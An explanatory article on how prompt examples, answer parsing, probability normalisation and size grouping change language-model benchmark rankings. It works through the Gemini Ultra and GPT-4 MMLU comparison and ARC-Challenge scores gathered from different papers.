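# How few-shot settings, answer parsing and size grouping change benchmark comparisons between language models

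## How a benchmark score and a ranking are produced

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with known answers, plus a procedure that turns a model's output into a score. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and public tables called leaderboards rank many models by them. For example, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) contains four-option questions from 57 subjects. GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems, comes from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues' *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021).

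Every benchmark score depends on the evaluation procedure as well as the model. Evaluators decide how many solved questions to include in the prompt, how to extract the answer from the model's text, and which models to compare because they are similar in size. Some of these decisions raise or lower every score without changing the ranking, while others change which model ranks first.

### From the question to the prompt

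A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, the software picks a token, appends it to the input and repeats. An evaluation harness is the program that builds the prompts, runs the model, reads the answers and computes the score. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), written by the developers of EleutherAI's widely used lm-eval harness, describes in detail how that harness works.

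Suppose the dataset holds a question about photosynthesis, four options and the reference answer B. A zero-shot prompt, one with no solved examples, could look like this:

```
Question: Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?
A. oxygen
B. carbon dioxide
C. nitrogen
D. helium
Answer:
```

A two-shot prompt puts two solved questions in front of it:

```
Question: Which organ pumps blood through the body?
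A. liver
B. heart
C. lung
D. kidney
Answer: B

Question: Which metal is liquid at room temperature?
A. iron
B. copper
C. mercury
D. zinc
Answer: C

Question: Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?
A. oxygen
B. carbon dioxide
C. nitrogen
D. helium
Answer:
```

Each solved question is an in-context example, or shot. The examples add text to the model's input but do not change its parameters. The vocabulary goes back to OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which reported zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot results separately. Its few-shot prompts typically contained 10 to 100 examples. Few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did, which was early evidence that examples help some models more than others.

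Examples can show a model how to solve the task, and they show what an answer should look like, here a single capital letter. Showing the format matters most for a base model, which has learned only to continue text and may follow "Answer:" with almost anything. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests and usually needs less of this prompting. In the lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert says that nearly everyone had moved to zero-shot prompts for such models by early 2025.

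The choice of examples is also a setting. Lm-eval takes them from a split reserved for them if the dataset has one, otherwise from the training or validation questions, and as a last resort from other test questions. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed evaluation standard, instead uses five examples picked by hand for each task, with the answer letters balanced so that a prompt does not contain, for example, four A's and one B.

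### Choosing an option by probability

Log-likelihood scoring lets the harness score the photosynthesis question without generating any text. The harness compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and picks the highest. Suppose the model assigns 0.30 to "B" as the next token, less than 0.10 to each of the other letters, and 0.40 to the word "Plants". B is the most probable of the four letters, so the model gets the point. A harness that let the model write would receive "Plants" and could mark the answer wrong. Restricting the comparison to valid options therefore helps a model that ranks the correct option highest but would not answer in the expected format. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes this difference between two implementations of MMLU.

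The prompts above use the multiple-choice formulation, in which the prompt lists all the options with letters and the harness scores the letter. In the cloze formulation, the prompt omits the options and ends after the question and the word "Answer:". The harness scores "oxygen", "carbon dioxide", "nitrogen" and "helium" one at a time as continuations. Gu and colleagues regard this as the more natural task for smaller base models, though it cannot properly handle an option such as "none of the above".

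In cloze scoring, longer phrases tend to score lower because the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the correct answer is "carbon dioxide" and another option is "oxygen", a single token with probability 0.10. If "carbon" has probability 0.12 and "dioxide" has probability 0.70 after "carbon", the correct answer gets only 0.084. Harnesses work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, so "oxygen" scores −2.30 and "carbon dioxide" −2.48. If the harness divides each sum by the number of tokens, "carbon dioxide" rises to −1.24 and becomes the higher-scoring option. Other harnesses divide by the number of characters or bytes, or compare each option's probability with its probability without the question. The choice of correction can therefore change whether a model gets the point, even when its outputs are identical.

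Log-likelihood scoring requires access to the model's probabilities. Many commercial services do not provide them, so the harness has to score those models from their generated text.

### Reading an answer out of text

The arithmetic question might ask how many pencils a school gets if it orders 45 boxes of 30. The reference answer is 1350. The prompt asks for the working, then the final number after four hash signs, which is the GSM8K convention. The model might write, "Each box holds 30 pencils, so the school orders 45 × 30 = 1,350. #### 1,350." The reasoning before the final answer is called a chain of thought. In a few-shot prompt, the solved examples would also include this reasoning and end with the hash signs and the answer.

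Now a program has to find the answer. Biderman and colleagues trace much of the difficulty of evaluation to this point: the same answer can take many forms, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two texts mean the same are language models themselves. Evaluators mostly avoid the problem by demanding a fixed form and searching for it. The rule or program that does the search is the answer extractor, and it is often a regular expression, a pattern that matches strings of a given form. Oumi, an open-source toolkit for training models, uses this one for GSM8K:

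`#### (\-?[0-9\.\,]+)`

- `####` and the space after it match exactly those characters.
- The round brackets mark the part to keep, so the extractor returns the number without the hash signs.
- `\-?` matches a minus sign if there is one. The question mark makes it optional, and a backslash tells the program to take the next character literally.
- `[0-9\.\,]` matches one character that is a digit, a full stop or a comma.
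- `+` means one or more of the preceding item, so the match runs on until some other character appears.

The pattern extracts "1,350." from the response above, including the comma and the final full stop. The reference answer is "1350", so a literal comparison would fail. Normalisation rewrites both answers into a common form, in this case without commas or trailing punctuation. The two strings then match, and the response scores 1.

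The pattern would have found nothing if the model had written "The answer is 1,350". It would also fail on "#### $1,350", because it doesn't allow for a dollar sign. Both are extraction failures, meaning that the extractor recovers no answer, and the harness usually counts the response as wrong. The extractor in XTuner, another training toolkit, offers a strict rule that requires the hash signs and a flexible one that takes the last number in the text. The flexible rule extracts the correct number from "The answer is 1,350", but returns 6 if the model adds that the pencils are for 6 classes.

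A strict extractor therefore measures both whether the model solved the problem and whether it followed the format. Biderman and colleagues point out that outsiders can hardly separate the two unless the evaluator publishes the extraction code or the model's outputs. Prompts differ in how explicitly they specify the format. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, compared the templates that four public code libraries use for one science test. Two prescribe the exact wording of the last line, one asks only for the letter, and one just tells the model to think step by step.

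### From single answers to a rank

Each question now has a score of 1 or 0, and a model's accuracy is the average of these scores. When a benchmark has parts of unequal size, the result also depends on how they are averaged. On MMLU, averaging over all questions gives larger subjects more weight, while averaging the 57 subject scores weights every subject equally. Biderman and colleagues report that the two averages can differ by several points. A model's rank is one plus the number of models with a higher average.

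### Why a change of settings can reorder models

Write the score of model i under setting s as a sum of three parts:

`score(i, s) = a_i + b_s + c_is`

Here a_i is model i's average score over the settings considered, and b_s is the amount by which setting s raises or lowers all models' scores together. The term c_is, which statisticians call an interaction, is the extra gain or loss specific to model i under setting s. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, fits a fuller version with further terms for the question and for randomness in sampling.

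Subtract the score of model B from that of model A under the same setting, and b_s drops out:

`difference = (a_A − a_B) + (c_As − c_Bs)`

A setting that lowers every model's score by ten points does not change their ranking. If model A has a higher average score across settings than model B, B ranks above A in a particular setting only when that setting's effect on the two models favours B by more than the difference between their averages.

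Suppose model A averages 78 and model B averages 76, a gap of 2 points. Five-shot prompts raise both scores by 5 points, and zero-shot prompts lower both by 5. There is also a model-specific effect, which raises A's score with examples and lowers it by the same amount without them, and does the reverse for B. This effect is half a point in the first case and 2 points in the second.

| Model-specific effects | Setting | Model A | Model B | Leader |
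|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | five-shot | 83.5 | 80.5 | A by 3 |
| 0.5 points | zero-shot | 72.5 | 71.5 | A by 1 |
| 2 points | five-shot | 85 | 79 | A by 6 |
| 2 points | zero-shot | 71 | 73 | B by 2 |

In the first two rows, both scores drop by about ten points and the order stays the same. In the last row, A loses 2 points and B gains 2. This 4-point difference is larger than A's 2-point lead, so B moves ahead. A plausible cause would be that A omits the hash signs more often when it has no examples to copy, which could happen without its arithmetic getting worse.

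The cancellation also requires both models to have the same setting. Comparing A's zero-shot 72.5 from the second row with B's five-shot 80.5 from the first makes B appear 8 points ahead, although A leads under either setting. The shared effect of the setting doesn't cancel here, so it looks like a difference between the models.

The formula describes scores but does not explain them. Its averages depend on which settings are included, and a setting's effects on different models cannot stay equal near the top of the scale, because a prompt that adds 5 points to a model scoring 70 cannot add 5 to one scoring 97. The formula is still useful because it draws attention to how much a setting's effect differs between models. Without knowing that, we can infer little about the ranking from how far the setting moves scores.

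### How much of a gap is chance

Even under one setting, a model's score would differ a little on another set of similar questions. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as the square root of p(1−p)/n for an accuracy p on n independent questions.

The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems. At an accuracy of 0.9, the standard error is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 1,319, which is 0.0083, or about 0.8 percentage points. With 200 questions, it is 0.021, or about 2.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, which is about 1.6 points for the larger test and 4.2 for the smaller one. Epoch AI ran one model on a 198-question test with different prompts and temperatures (temperature controls randomness in the choice of tokens). The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and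 Epoch AI could not distinguish the differences from chance.

The formula treats the questions as a sample from a wider population. Someone who cares only about these 1,319 problems has no such sampling error, though the score of a model sampled at a temperature above zero will still vary from run to run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls these two sources of error data noise and prediction noise. Averaging several answers per question reduces only prediction noise. It does not reduce the error that comes from the prompt, and Messing stresses that adding questions to the benchmark does not reduce that error either.

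The simplest way to calculate the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is to square the two standard errors, add them and take the square root. This is correct if the models answered different sets of questions. Usually they answered the same questions, and both tend to fail on the hard ones, so much of the error from the choice of questions is common to both scores. Comparing the models question by question removes this shared error.

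If model A gets 180 of 200 questions right and model B gets 172, A leads by 4 percentage points. The simple method gives this difference a standard error of 3.2 points, so the lead could easily be chance. The result changes if both models are right on 170 questions and both wrong on 18, while A alone is right on 10 and B alone on 2. The standard error computed from the question-level differences is then 1.7 points, and the lead exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. If the models instead disagreed on 42 questions, with 25 in A's favour and 17 in B's, the standard error would be 3.2 points again, but each model's accuracy would be unchanged, so the published accuracies alone don't show which case applies.

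Wang found that, across many benchmarks, the paired standard error of the difference between two models is generally about as large as the standard error of a single model's score when each model answers each question once. On a coding test with 164 problems and models scoring near 50%, pairing lowers the smallest significant difference from 11 points to 8. Also averaging many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

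Such tests can give a model a range of ranks instead of a single rank. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) test every pair of models, correct for the number of tests, and count how many models are significantly better or worse than each one. If two models in a set of ten are significantly better than a given model and five are significantly worse, its rank is between third and fifth.

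### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Researchers often use Kendall's tau to compare whole rankings. Two rankings agree on a pair of models if both put the pair in the same order. Tau is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs.

If one setting ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C, the rankings disagree on two of the six pairs (A and B, C and D) and agree on the other four. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs they agree on minus the number they disagree on, divided by the total number of pairs. Here it is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. If only A and B had changed places, it would be (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

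Tau depends only on the order of the models, not on the gaps between their scores. Swapping two neighbours lowers it by the same amount whether their scores differ by a tenth of a point or by ten points, and whether they are at the top or the bottom of the ranking. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, models in the middle of the table had such similar scores that a change of one or two hundredths could move a model several places. A low tau among models with similar scores may therefore reflect mostly noise.

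### Size classes

Many comparisons cover only models of one size class, meaning models with similar parameter counts. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training and must keep in memory. At two bytes each, 7 billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes and 70 billion about 140, so a user with a single ordinary graphics card cannot run the larger model however well it scores. Larger models also tend to cost more per answer. If a table combined all sizes, a model from a small developer that cannot pay for the largest training runs would rank near the bottom, even if it were the best model the developer's budget allowed.

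Grouping models by size doesn't change their scores, only which models they are compared with, so a model that ranks eighth overall can rank first in its size class. The ranking also depends on how size is measured. A dense model uses practically all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, so its size can be given as total parameters, which are all those it stores, or active parameters, which are the smaller number that process one token. Memory use depends mainly on total parameters and computation per token on active parameters. The same model can fall into different size classes depending on which count is used.

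## Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU: one table, different prompting

On 6 December 2023 Google announced Gemini, a family of models in three sizes. Pichai and Hassabis (2023), in *Introducing Gemini*, wrote that the largest, Gemini Ultra, had scored 90.0% on MMLU and was the first model to outperform human experts. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, had put expert performance at 89.8%. The best earlier score was 86.4%, from OpenAI's GPT-4.

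The two models' scores came from different procedures. The table of text benchmarks in Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives the setting under each score. Ultra's 90.04% is labelled "CoT@32" and GPT-4's 86.4% is labelled "5-shot". The same row also gives Ultra's 5-shot score, 83.7%, which is 2.7 points lower than GPT-4's.

### What CoT@32 means

"CoT" stands for chain of thought, and 32 is the number of times the model works through each question. Google calls the method uncertainty-routed chain of thought. It has four steps:

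1. The model writes 32 separate chains of thought, each ending in an answer. Because the sampling is partly random, the chains and their answers can differ.
2. The software finds the most common answer.
3. If that answer's share of the 32 passes a threshold, it becomes the final answer.
4. Otherwise the software ignores the vote and uses the greedy answer, the option the model rates most probable without any chain of thought.

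Google set the threshold separately for each model, using MMLU's validation questions and not the test questions.

Suppose the threshold is 60%. On one question, 24 of the 32 chains (75%) end in B, so the answer is B. On another, 13 chains end in A, 11 in C and 8 in D. A leads with only 41%, so the software uses the greedy answer instead, which could be C.

The 32 in "CoT@32" is the number of samples, meaning the model answers the same prompt 32 times. It is easy to misread as the number of in-context examples, which the label doesn't give. Adding examples would lengthen the prompt, but the model would still answer once. DeepLearning.AI's article *Google’s Multimodal Challenger* made this mistake when it attributed Ultra's score to chain-of-thought prompting "with 32 examples" and contrasted this with the usual 5-shot setting. The article was right that GPT-4 did better at 5-shot.

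### The two models under matching settings

An appendix to *Gemini* gives both models' scores for greedy answers, a plain majority vote over 32 samples, and routed voting. Together with the 5-shot scores, these allow four comparisons.

| Setting | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-shot | 83.7 | 86.4 | GPT-4 by 2.7 |
| Greedy answer | 84.0 | 84.2 | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| Majority vote over 32 samples | 85.0 | about 87.3 | GPT-4 by about 2.3 |
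| Routed voting over 32 samples | 90.0 | 87.3 | Ultra by 2.7 |

GPT-4 leads in three of the four comparisons, but its lead with greedy answers is too small to be meaningful. MMLU has roughly 14,000 test questions, so the standard error of such a difference is about 0.3 points. The other three gaps are much larger than chance would explain.

The 5-shot comparison is loose because Google measured Ultra's score itself but took GPT-4's from OpenAI. The two companies may have used different examples, wording or software for reading the answer letter. When Google ran GPT-4 through OpenAI's API, greedy answers scored 84.2%, 2.2 points below OpenAI's 5-shot figure. For Ultra, the greedy and 5-shot scores differ by only 0.3 points. Some of GPT-4's 5-shot lead may therefore come from how OpenAI ran the test.

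The scores partly explain why routing helps Ultra so much more, provided that Google used the same samples for plain and routed voting. Routed voting uses the majority answer where the chains mostly agree and the immediate, greedy answer everywhere else. Ultra scores 84.0 with greedy answering and 90.0 with routed voting, so voting gains 6 points, measured over the whole test, on the questions where the chains mostly agree. Plain voting can differ from routed voting only on the questions where the chains disagree. Ultra scores 85.0 with plain voting, so on those questions voting loses 5 points compared with greedy answering.

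For GPT-4, voting gains 3.1 points where the chains agree and loses almost nothing where they disagree. Alternatively, its agreement threshold may have been so low that few questions fell below it. Either way, switching the vote off could improve the score only slightly.

Switching from greedy answers to routed voting adds 6.0 points to Ultra's score and 3.1 to GPT-4's. Because Ultra gains 2.9 points more, it overtakes GPT-4, which leads by 0.2 points with greedy answers.

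The mismatch between the two headline settings accounts for only about 0.9 points of Ultra's 3.6-point lead. Ultra would still have been first if Google had used its own routed run of GPT-4 instead of the 5-shot figure. The decision to rank the models by routed voting mattered more, because Google's team introduced that method in the same report and it helped Google's model most. The claim about human experts also depends on that decision, since Ultra passes their 89.8% only with routed voting, and then by 0.24 points, about one standard error.

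The effect on rank was larger for Gemini Pro, the next model down in size. In the table, it scores 79.13% with routed voting over 8 samples and 71.8% at 5-shot. The higher score puts it fourth of the nine models in the MMLU row, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude 2 (78.5%) and Google's older PaLM 2-L (78.4%), while the lower score would put it seventh, behind xAI's Grok 1 (73.0%). Those three other models all had 5-shot prompts and no voting, though Claude 2 also used chain of thought.

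### Mixed settings in the rest of the table

The table covers eight other benchmarks, and Ultra and GPT-4 have the same number of in-context examples on all of them except GSM8K and DROP. Some of Ultra's leads on those six are very small. It scores 53.2% against GPT-4's 52.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 83.6% against 83.1% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks.

On GSM8K, Ultra's 94.4% comes from a majority vote over 32 samples. GPT-4's 92.0% is labeled "SFT & 5-shot CoT", where SFT means supervised fine-tuning, further training on example answers. Google describes the 92% as the result of "the same prompting technique" as Ultra's, which does not match the table. In the same row, PaLM 2-L had five examples, Grok 1 had eight, and Claude 2 scored 88.0% with none, above the 86.5% that Gemini Pro reached by voting over 32 samples. This row does not show how much of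 Ultra's 2.4-point lead over GPT-4 is due to voting. On MMLU, plain voting raised GPT-4's score by about 3 points, but the gain on arithmetic could be quite different.

DROP is a reading-comprehension test scored by F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference. Ultra scores 82.4 with "variable shots", and GPT-4 scores 80.9 with three examples. Google took GPT-4's score from OpenAI. "Variable" means that the number of examples changed during the test, but the table doesn't show how, so it isn't enough on its own to repeat the run.

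On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, both models had ten examples, and GPT-4 scored 95.3% to Ultra's 87.8%. Google then trained Ultra for a hundred extra steps on web extracts corresponding to HellaSwag's training set. With a single example, Ultra now scored 96.0%, while GPT-4 scored 92.3% when Google ran it. Google concluded that the benchmark is sensitive to what is in the training data, and kept the lower 87.8% in the table. Giving both models the same number of examples doesn't make a comparison fair if one has trained on material much closer to the test. GPT-4's two scores also differ by 3 points, which could be due to the number of examples or the change of evaluator.

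### What Google disclosed

The launch-day version of *Gemini* already included both models' 5-shot scores, the routed run of GPT-4 and, in an appendix, the greedy and plain-voting scores. Google also tuned GPT-4's threshold separately, although it could have skipped this step, and reported that Gemini Ultra scored below GPT-4 on HellaSwag.

Google's web page for Gemini put 90.0% next to GPT-4's 86.4%, with the label "5-shot* (reported)" and a footnote saying that evaluations of previous best models "use different prompting techniques". Readers had to open the technical report to learn that GPT-4 scored higher when both models were tested 5-shot. In the announcement, Pichai and Hassabis mentioned a "new benchmark approach to MMLU", but described it only as a way for Gemini to think more carefully about difficult questions. The Decoder's *Microsoft puts GPT-4 ahead of Gemini Ultra again, using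 Google's own tricks* called the launch messaging "somewhat misleading", which seems about right.

### Should each model appear at its best?

There is a serious case for mixing settings in one table. A format that suits one model can lower another's score, so giving every model the same prompt may measure how well each one fits that prompt. Users who need accurate answers will also look for the settings that work best with their model. On this view, a table should show what each model can do, with the settings labeled if that takes 32 samples for one model and five examples for another.

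The best setting is hard to find because an evaluator can try only some prompts. The highest score found is therefore a lower bound on what the model can reach. One model's bound may be higher than another's because someone searched harder for a prompt that suits it. A company comparing its own model with a competitor's has an obvious motive to search harder for its own.

Six days after Google's launch, Microsoft, which sells access to GPT-4, supplied a test of this. Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* (2023) reported 90.10% for GPT-4 on MMLU, using a prompting method called Medprompt+. It builds on Medprompt, which Microsoft had developed for medical questions. A summary from the teaching site DAIR.AI Academy, *Medprompt*, lists three components:

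- For each test question, the software looks up the most similar solved questions and uses them as the in-context examples.
- GPT-4 itself writes the chains of thought that go with those examples.
- The software asks the question several times with the options in a different order, then combines the answers. If the model tends to favour, say, the first option, the shuffling spreads that preference over all the options.

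GPT-4 scored 89.1% with five such calls per question and 89.56% with 20. Medprompt+ added a simpler prompt and a procedure in which GPT-4 helps decide how to combine the two sets of answers, based on how confident it appears to be in each. Microsoft noted that Google's team had combined complex and simple queries in a related way.

Microsoft's 90.10% for GPT-4 is 0.06 points above Ultra's score, or about eight questions out of 14,000. The gap is no evidence that GPT-4 is the better model, but the result does show that Google's routed run had not found GPT-4's best setting. With GPT-4, five Medprompt calls scored almost 2 points higher than Google's 32 samples, and the work took Microsoft "just a couple of days". Ultra might also score above 90.04% with Medprompt+, which Microsoft did not apply to it. Outsiders could not fully check Microsoft's result, because the method needed confidence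 scores that OpenAI's public interface did not yet provide.

Microsoft's post also has a second table that mixes settings in the same way as Google's. It compares GPT-4 with the Ultra scores that Google had published:

| Benchmark | GPT-4 setting | GPT-4 | Ultra setting | Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | zero-shot | 95.27 | majority vote over 32 samples | 94.4 |
| MATH | zero-shot | 68.42 | 4-shot | 53.2 |
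| HumanEval (coding) | zero-shot | 87.8 | zero-shot | 74.4 |
| DROP | zero-shot, chain of thought | 83.7 | variable shots | 82.4 |

On GSM8K the mismatch probably worked against GPT-4, which was given no examples and, as far as the label shows, no vote. But the larger differences are hard to explain by prompting. Google's table listed GPT-4 at 52.9% on MATH and 67.0% on HumanEval. In its chart of MMLU scores, Microsoft refers to "GPT-4-1106", the November 2023 version, so "GPT-4" may well mean different models in the two companies' tables.

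The argument for showing each model at its best therefore holds only if the evaluator puts similar effort into finding good settings for each model and reports how much compute the best setting uses per question. Neither company did this. Their results are compatible with The Decoder's conclusion that the two models were about equal.

### What launch tables disclose in late 2026

The table Google DeepMind used to present Gemini 4 in autumn 2026 does not include MMLU. It compares two Gemini 4 models with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 on 17 benchmarks, many of which have the model repair software or operate a computer as an agent. A notes column lists units and subsets, such as "Offline subset" for a computer-use test. It does not list the number of examples or samples, or the level of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

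The number of examples in the prompt now matters much less. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Microsoft researchers tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. Even without special prompting, o1-preview largely outperformed GPT-4 models that used Medprompt, and few-shot prompts made its results worse. Combining several answers still helped but was expensive. For such models, the settings to check are therefore the number of answers sampled and the reasoning effort.

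Google gives some of this information in separate documents. In its 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google stated that all the model's scores were pass@1, or one attempt per question, with no majority voting unless indicated. Google stated the same rule in a February 2026 note on Gemini 3 Deep Think, and added that Google DeepMind had averaged several trials on small benchmarks to reduce variance. Most scores for competing models came from their developers, by default at the maximum reasoning setting. Different companies had therefore run the tests behind a single row, as with GPT-4's 86.4% in 2023.

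Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the corresponding note for Gemini 3.5 Flash, gives the source of individual scores. Google computed the Gemini results on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, and took those on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, from the test organiser's leaderboard.

Some results in the Gemini 4 table come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so readers have to look up the settings in the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which gives the number of repeats and the scoring rule for each test. One office-work test uses three runs per task and pass@1 scoring. A data-analysis test uses five runs and counts a task as solved only if all five succeed. Requiring every run to succeed can only lower a model's single-attempt score or leave it unchanged, whereas voting over 32 samples can raise it.

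Anthropic discloses effort levels for at least some results. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it corrected the effort level for Fable 5's best result on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from "max" to "high". Reporting only the result at maximum effort would therefore have understated the model's best score.

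## ARC-Challenge scores gathered from different papers

Google and Microsoft each put scores from different settings into one table. Readers can also mix settings when they collect scores from several papers. Gu and colleagues show this with ARC-Challenge, whose test set has 1,172 grade-school science questions. Nearly all have four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

"OLMES: A Standard for Language Model Evaluations" lists published ARC-Challenge scores for seven base models from six sources: Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard; the papers that introduced Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Falcon and OLMo; and Meta's model card for Llama 3. It also reports scores from its own runs under OLMES, the standard it proposes. The table below shows four of the models. The number before "B" in each name is the parameter count in billions.

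| Source | Examples in prompt | Formulation | Falcon-7B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 25 | cloze | 47.9 | 53.1 | 59.4 | 60.2 |
| Llama 2 paper | 0 | cloze | 42.4 | 45.9 | 49.4 | – |
| Mistral 7B paper | 0 | probably cloze | – | 43.2 | 48.8 | – |
| Falcon paper | 0 | cloze | 44.5 | 45.9 | 49.4 | – |
| OLMo paper | 0 | cloze | 47.5 | 48.5 | – | – |
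| Llama 3 model card | 25 | multiple-choice | – | 53.7 | 67.6 | 78.6 |
| OLMES | 5 | better of the two | 49.7 | 54.2 | 67.3 | 79.3 |

### A lead that comes from mixing sources

Llama2-7B scores higher than Falcon-7B in every source that lists both models, by 53.1 to 47.9 on the leaderboard and by 45.9 to 42.4 in the Llama 2 paper. But a reader who takes Falcon-7B's score from the leaderboard and Llama2-7B's from the Llama 2 paper would see Falcon-7B ahead by 47.9 to 45.9.

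Falcon-7B scores 5.5 points higher on the leaderboard than in the Llama 2 paper, and Llama2-7B scores 7.2 points higher. A reader who compares Falcon-7B's leaderboard score with Llama2-7B's score from the paper will see Falcon-7B ahead by 2 points, although it trails by 3.5 points when both scores come from the paper.

Llama2-7B's lead is 1.4 points in the Falcon paper and 1.0 in the OLMo paper. The standard error of a score near 50% on this test is about 1.5 points, so neither lead is strong evidence on its own. The Falcon paper's scores for both Llama 2 models are identical to those in the Llama 2 paper. Falcon's developers probably copied them, in which case the 1.4-point gap is between scores from two different evaluators.

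Mixing sources can also exaggerate a real difference. The Mistral paper gives Mistral-7B 55.5, and the Llama 3 model card gives Llama3-8B 78.6, a gap of 23 points. When Gu and colleagues ran both models under OLMES, Mistral-7B scored 78.6 and Llama3-8B scored 79.3.

### The same number of examples and a different gap

ARC-Challenge scores from different sources may not be comparable even when the number of examples is the same. Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B score 59.4 and 60.2 on the leaderboard, which uses the cloze formulation. They score 67.6 and 78.6 on the Llama 3 model card, which uses the multiple-choice formulation. Both tests are "25-shot ARC-Challenge", but the gap between the models is 0.8 points on the leaderboard and 11 on the model card.

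These two sources could differ in other ways, such as the choice of examples. Gu and colleagues also ran each model in both formulations with five examples, which makes the effect of the formulation much clearer:

| Model | Cloze | Multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 31.4 | 24.1 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 49.7 | 27.2 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 51.2 | 66.9 |
| Llama2-7B | 54.2 | 52.6 |
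| Llama2-13B | 56.2 | 67.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 57.1 | 79.3 |
| Llama3-70B | 69.0 | 93.7 |

Llama3-8B leads Llama2-13B by 0.9 points in the cloze format and by 12 in multiple-choice, much as in the published scores. Some pairs change order between formats. For example, Llama2-7B is 3 points ahead of OLMo-7B-0424 in cloze and 14.3 behind in multiple-choice. Biderman and colleagues also found that, with no examples in the prompt, Mistral-7B led Llama-2-7B by 6.6 points in cloze and by 29.6 when the prompt listed lettered options.

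Developers seldom say which formulation they used. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) tries to infer it by running 12 models both ways and checking which result is closer to the published score. The closer result was within about 2 points of the published score for ten models, but more than 5 points off for Yi 6B and Gemma 2 27B, so the formulation inferred for those two is less certain.

By this method, Mistral 7B's published score of 55.5 came from cloze and Qwen 14B's 84.4 came from multiple-choice. In Borchmann's own runs, Mistral 7B scored 54.1 and Qwen 14B 47.3 in cloze, while Mistral 7B scored 74.6 and Qwen 14B 86.6 in multiple-choice. Comparing the published scores therefore overstates Qwen 14B's lead in multiple-choice and gets the order wrong for cloze.

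Even one developer's published scores for the same model may mix cloze and lettered-option formats. Borchmann found that Mixtral 8x7B's published zero-shot score matched the cloze format, while Biderman and colleagues could reproduce its published 25-shot score only with lettered options.

### What the published scores cannot show about examples

The table can't show how much 25 examples help, because isolating their effect requires runs in which nothing else changes. The leaderboard and the Llama 2 paper both used cloze and adjusted for answer length in the same way, and the leaderboard's scores are 5 to 10 points higher for the four models that appear in both. But different teams ran the tests, and their prompts and software may have differed too. The OLMo paper reports 47.5 for Falcon-7B without any examples, almost the same as the leaderboard's 47.9 with 25, but it adjusted the probabilities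 differently, which could have made up for the missing examples.

Multiple-choice scores agree more closely across these sources than cloze scores do. The Llama 3 model card and Gu and colleagues' runs differ by at most 1.1 points on the three Llama models they share, even though the model card's scores use 25 examples and Gu and colleagues' use five. Cloze scores for Llama2-7B alone range from 43.2 to 54.2. Three models are too few to establish a general rule, and differences between the two multiple-choice procedures could have offset each other.

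### Four ways to compare the options' probabilities

Part of the variation in cloze scores comes from normalisation, here the correction applied to the options' probabilities. Let `P(a|q)` be the probability of answer `a` after the prompt `q`. Gu and colleagues compare four ways of scoring it:

- No normalisation: `ln P(a|q)`
- Per token: `ln P(a|q) / number of tokens in a`
- Per character: `ln P(a|q) / number of characters in a`
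- Pointwise mutual information (PMI): `ln [P(a|q) / P(a|u)]`, where `u` is just the word "Answer:" without a question

PMI measures how much the question raises the probability of an answer. This helps when the correct answer is an unusual phrase. A model may give "Whirlpool bath" a lower probability than "Bathtub" regardless of the question, and PMI corrects for this difference.

Suppose the question is what causes day and night on Earth. One wrong option is "the Moon", which has two tokens and 8 characters. The correct option is "the rotation of Earth", which has four tokens and 21 characters. After the question, the model gives "the Moon" a probability of 0.02 and "the rotation of Earth" 0.01. After "Answer:" alone, it gives them 0.001 and 0.00001, respectively.

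| Normalisation | "the Moon" | "the rotation of Earth" | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.91 | −4.61 | the Moon |
| Per token | −1.96 | −1.15 | the rotation of Earth |
| Per character | −0.49 | −0.22 | the rotation of Earth |
| PMI | 3.00 | 6.91 | the rotation of Earth |

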